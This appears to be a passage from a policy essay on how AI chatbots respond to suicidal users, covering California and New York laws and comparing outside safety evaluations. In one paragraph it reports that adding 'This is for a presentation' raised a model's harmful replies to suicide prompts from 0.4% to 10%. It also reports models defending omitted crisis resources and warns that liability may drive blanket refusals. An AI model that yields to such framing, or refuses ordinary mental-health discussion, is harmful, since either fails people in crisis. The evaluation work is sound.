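| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None | Not stated |

An empty entry does not prove that a company ignored a source. Staff may have read the trials on asking people about suicide and written a sensible rule without citing them. But neither outsiders nor a new employee deciding whether to change the rule can tell whether it was based on evidence or habit.

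### What the companies and their critics agree on

Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer as preparatory reading for the Partnership on AI's March 2026 workshop and revised it lightly afterwards. The workshop brought more than 50 people to OpenAI's New York offices. Participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to measure their own systems against their own rubrics, and they made a shared benchmark a near-term priority. They also wanted a neutral third party to hold sensitive conversation data for researchers, and they wanted future work to centre on affected users, such as adolescents at risk.

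The primer covers disagreement more openly than the companies' documents do. It describes a debate among mental health professionals about whether anyone should assess suicide risk, given how often the risk labels are wrong. It does not propose a way to weigh clinicians' views against survivors' views or trial results, and the workshop left that to later guidance.

Some of its recommendations are better supported than others. Participants called for "warm handoffs", in which a provider personally connects someone with the next service instead of passing on a number. Saltz and Leibowicz write that research found these significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. The study they cite, by Anand and Desai, was about engagement with mental health services inside a children's clinic. Getting a teenager to an appointment in the same building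 is very different from getting a stranger on the internet to talk to a crisis counsellor, so the study is only indirect evidence for chatbots. A warm handoff may still be the better design, and a developer could test it.

### What California and New York demand

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It probably also covers general-purpose chatbots, because many people use them for company as well as work.

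An operator must keep a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and publish details of it. The protocol must include a notification referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

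New York's shorter law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, requires "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation, including a referral when the system detects it. According to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*, the law came into force in November 2025, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law sets no standard of evidence for detection or referral.

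The California law uses the phrase "evidence-based" once, where it requires operators to use evidence-based methods "for measuring suicidal ideation". It does not define the phrase, and a company could read it in at least three ways.

- It could mean a validated clinical instrument such as the Columbia scale, which clinicians use to structure their questions about suicide. A chatbot would then have to put those questions to its users.
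- It could mean a classifier that the company has checked against clinicians' judgements. This fits the technology best, but the law sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't require the company to publish the result.
- It could mean any method with some research behind it, which would exclude almost nothing.

On any of these readings, the phrase covers only measurement. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, takes it to cover detection, which is nearly the same. The law does not require evidence that the mandatory referral helps. California has in effect adopted the helpline rule from the first section, including its untested causal claim.

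The measurement also has no obvious use within the law. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they have, and the report may contain nothing else. An earlier version of the bill, summarised by the California State Assembly, would have required them to report how often suicidal ideation arose and to undergo regular outside audits, but the final text includes neither requirement. The sentence about evidence-based methods may be left over from the version in which companies had to publish what they measured.

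A count of referrals is a poor substitute, because it depends on how the company sets its classifier. In the earlier example of a million users, a classifier with 99% specificity flagged 11,335 people and one with 99.9% specificity flagged 2,349. If every flag led to one referral, the first company would report nearly five times as many referrals, although their users were equally suicidal and both classifiers caught the same 1,350 real cases. A reader of the state's website could wrongly conclude that the first chatbot attracts more people in crisis or helps them more.

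Parts of the California law could also discourage good replies. Operators must report any protocol to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". This doesn't necessarily require them to have such a protocol, but a nervous company might read it as a reason to stop its model from asking "Are you thinking about killing yourself?", a question that the trials give no reason to avoid.

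Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* extends this argument, saying that if companies face liability for any conversation later linked to harm, they will push 988 at every mention of distress or refuse to discuss mental health, whether or not that helps. Companies do have this incentive, because it is easier to prove in court that a notification was missing than that a reply was cold. But the California law is narrower than Techdirt's worst case. It makes companies liable for breaking its requirements, and a company can meet the referral requirement with a banner while the model continues the conversation. The law also leaves room for trials that compare two ways of giving the number, provided every user who expresses suicidal thoughts gets the number.

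Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed further bills to protect children in September 2026, including limits on chatbot sessions. A session limit would affect a teenager with nobody else to talk to at 2 a.m. in much the same way as the "blackout hours" that OpenAI promised parents.

### What outside tests count as a failure

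Three recent studies give very different impressions of how safe chatbots are, partly because they define failure differently.

| Study | What it examined | What counts against the system |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | 77 model variants talking to 157 simulated users | Harmful behaviours, and a lack of helpful ones, from a list of 14 |
| Rein and colleagues | 25 models, 718 test conversations | Any unmet criterion that a clinician set for that conversation |
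| Stamatis and colleagues | 20,000 real conversations with Ash | A user at risk who received no crisis resources |

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published its evaluation in August 2026. It generated more than 50,000 conversations about suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania, and had other models judge them. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours used as criteria. Transluce describes half of these as clinically validated, with well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other half as exploratory. Few other tests make this distinction. Developers could label their rules the same way.

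Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide in these conversations. They reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of them, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the user's situation as a task. Recent models still helped write a story about suicide even when the details suggested it was about the user. That behaviour is reasonably placed in the exploratory half, because nobody has established whether writing such a story makes a suicidal person worse or gives them an outlet.

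According to Axios, Transluce also found that help and harm increasingly appear in the same reply, for example when a model urges someone to seek support and then supplies the suicide-related writing they asked for. A test that checks only for a helpline number would pass that reply. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases in 300 role plays that 50 clinicians designed for the company Mpathic.

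DistressBench, by Rein and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, sets a more demanding standard. Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria, weighted by importance. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model recognised the crisis, it missed at least one action the clinician had asked for, such as naming a particular service.

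That figure includes suicidal users who did get a referral. The researchers examined 200 of these incomplete replies and found that the model had offered some route to human help in 94.5% of cases and had named a crisis line or emergency service in 77%. It had offered no route in only 5.5%, which is about 2% of the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis.

Other experts would dispute several of the choices behind DistressBench. A language model drafted most of the lists of criteria from clinicians' notes, and clinicians then rewrote most of the wording. The drafting instructions included a fixed set of topics, so every conversation has a criterion about disclaimers. Twenty-two of the 25 models met 11% or less of the disclaimer criteria. But OpenAI's specification counts it as a violation if the model merely says that it is not a therapist and refers the user to a crisis line.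 A model that has learned to avoid that reply may lose points on DistressBench for following its developer's rule.

The test also favours long replies, because each extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion on the clinicians' lists. The top model's median reply was 747 words long, compared with 320 across all the models, and a simple adjustment for length moved that model from first place to seventh. Someone in crisis might not read 747 words, judging by Whiteside's description of suicidal tunnel vision, and a survivor might reasonably prefer three sentences.

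Rein and colleagues also showed models one of their own failed replies beside a reply that met the criterion, and asked which was the better message to send. For 85% of the lost weight, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion once told what to look for, but did not judge it the better one. The models' explanations often defended leaving out the resource. These explanations could be rationalisations, or they could reflect a different standard learned from their developers. The researchers treat the choice between the standards as a clinical question that their test can't answer.

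### Why failures looked rarer in real conversations

In January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues reported far fewer failures in real use. They used a language model to check 20,000 conversations with Ash from September and December 2025 for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, running it four times on each. Clinical psychologists then reviewed conversations that this model had flagged but Ash's own safety classifier had missed, and found 80 that involved risk. Ash had still given crisis resources in 77 of these. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent, so the review found no suicidal user who had gone without resources.

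Most of the gap between 0.015% (three failures in 20,000) and 35.3% disappears when the two studies use the same definition and the same denominator. Most people who open Ash are not in danger that day, so the fair denominator is the number of conversations that involved risk. The language model flagged 800, and the psychologists cleared 264 of them. If the remaining 536 all involved risk, the failure rate was 3 in 536, or about 0.6%. The comparable figure from DistressBench is about 2%, the share of cases in which a model recognised the crisis but offered no route to help.

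If 2.7% of ordinary conversations involve risk (536 in 20,000) and 2% of those fail, about 0.05% of all conversations fail. That is more than three times Ash's rate. Ash may be better than the general models, or its banner may have appeared when the model missed the risk. Rein and colleagues tested models without any banner, and Transluce found that banners were the main reason the consumer apps were safer than the bare models. The comparison is also incomplete, because the 2% leaves out conversations in which a model never detected the crisis.

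The Ash figure is a lower bound, as Stamatis and colleagues say, because no one read the conversations that the language model did not flag. The search was also less thorough in December, when a conversation went to the psychologists only if at least three of the four runs had flagged it, compared with at least one in September. All three failures came from September, so the absence of failures in December could reflect a better product or the less thorough search.

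The researchers, most of whom work for Ash's maker, argue that tests can overstate how often a system fails in practice. They compare the real conversations with test "failure" rates of 0.4% to 11.27% for Ash. The 11.27% is the average share of direct answers to the 30 questions from the RAND study, so telling someone how many Americans die by suicide each year counts as a failure. The 0.4% is the share of harmful replies to a set of dangerous prompts about suicide and self-harm, and it rose to 10% when the tester added "This is for a presentation." The audit measured only whether users at risk received crisis resources, not whether replies were harmful, so it cannot show that harmful replies are rarer in real life.

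One of the three failures shows how narrow that standard is. A user talked with Ash about an urge to self-harm. Ash gave no helpline number, so the audit counts the conversation as a failure, even though the user later wrote that the urge had gone away and that Ash had helped "so much". A conversation in which the user received the number would count as a success, even if the user then closed the app in despair.

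### What only developers can find out

Outsiders can simulate a suicidal user, but they can't see what real users do after the model replies. A developer can see whether a user who was shown a helpline tapped it, came back the next day, showed signs of crisis again or never returned. OpenAI could also ask willing users what happened after it alerted a trusted contact. None of the companies has published results of this kind. OpenAI's estimate that undesired replies fell by 65% is based on how often the model followed the company's taxonomy and doesn't measure how users fared.

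Companies have good reasons to be careful with these records. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that chatbots generally lack the consent procedures and legal protections that cover medical records in the United States. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that detecting suicidal thoughts may require companies to analyse and keep sensitive information, which could conflict with their privacy duties. People who fear being sent to hospital might stop confiding in a chatbot if they learned that researchers were reading the chats.

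Some research is possible within those limits. For Transluce's evaluation, OpenAI and Anthropic analysed users' chats themselves and passed on anonymised patterns instead of conversations. To test whether Claude can recover from a bad start, Anthropic uses real conversations that users chose to share through a feedback button. In the Ash study, users opted in, the researchers removed identifying details, and a university ethics board approved the work.

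Studying only users who consent introduces a bias of its own, because the people most afraid of exposure are the least likely to agree. A developer can partly check for this with totals that identify nobody, for instance by comparing how often users who consented and users who declined tapped on the helpline. If the two groups behave alike, results from the users who consented are more likely to hold for those who declined.

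Finding out whether a rule prevents deaths would be much harder. Suppose a developer compared two versions of a crisis reply among users whose risk of suicide matched that of the earlier self-harm cohort, about 0.44% a year. By the formula from the previous section, detecting a 10% reduction in deaths would take roughly 345,000 people in each group. They would have to agree to let someone, perhaps the neutral third party that the workshop proposed, match their accounts to death records a year later. OpenAI estimates that more than a million of its users show signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, so it might find enough volunteers. A smaller company would not, and even OpenAI would probably have replaced the model before the results came in.

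A developer could find out more quickly by inviting users who had seen either version to say the next day whether they had contacted anyone and whether they would confide in the chatbot again. Many would not reply, as in the Koko trial, so the developer would have to check whether one version had led more people to drop out than the other. People who have been suicidal could help choose the questions and say whether a message the next morning would feel like care or like surveillance.
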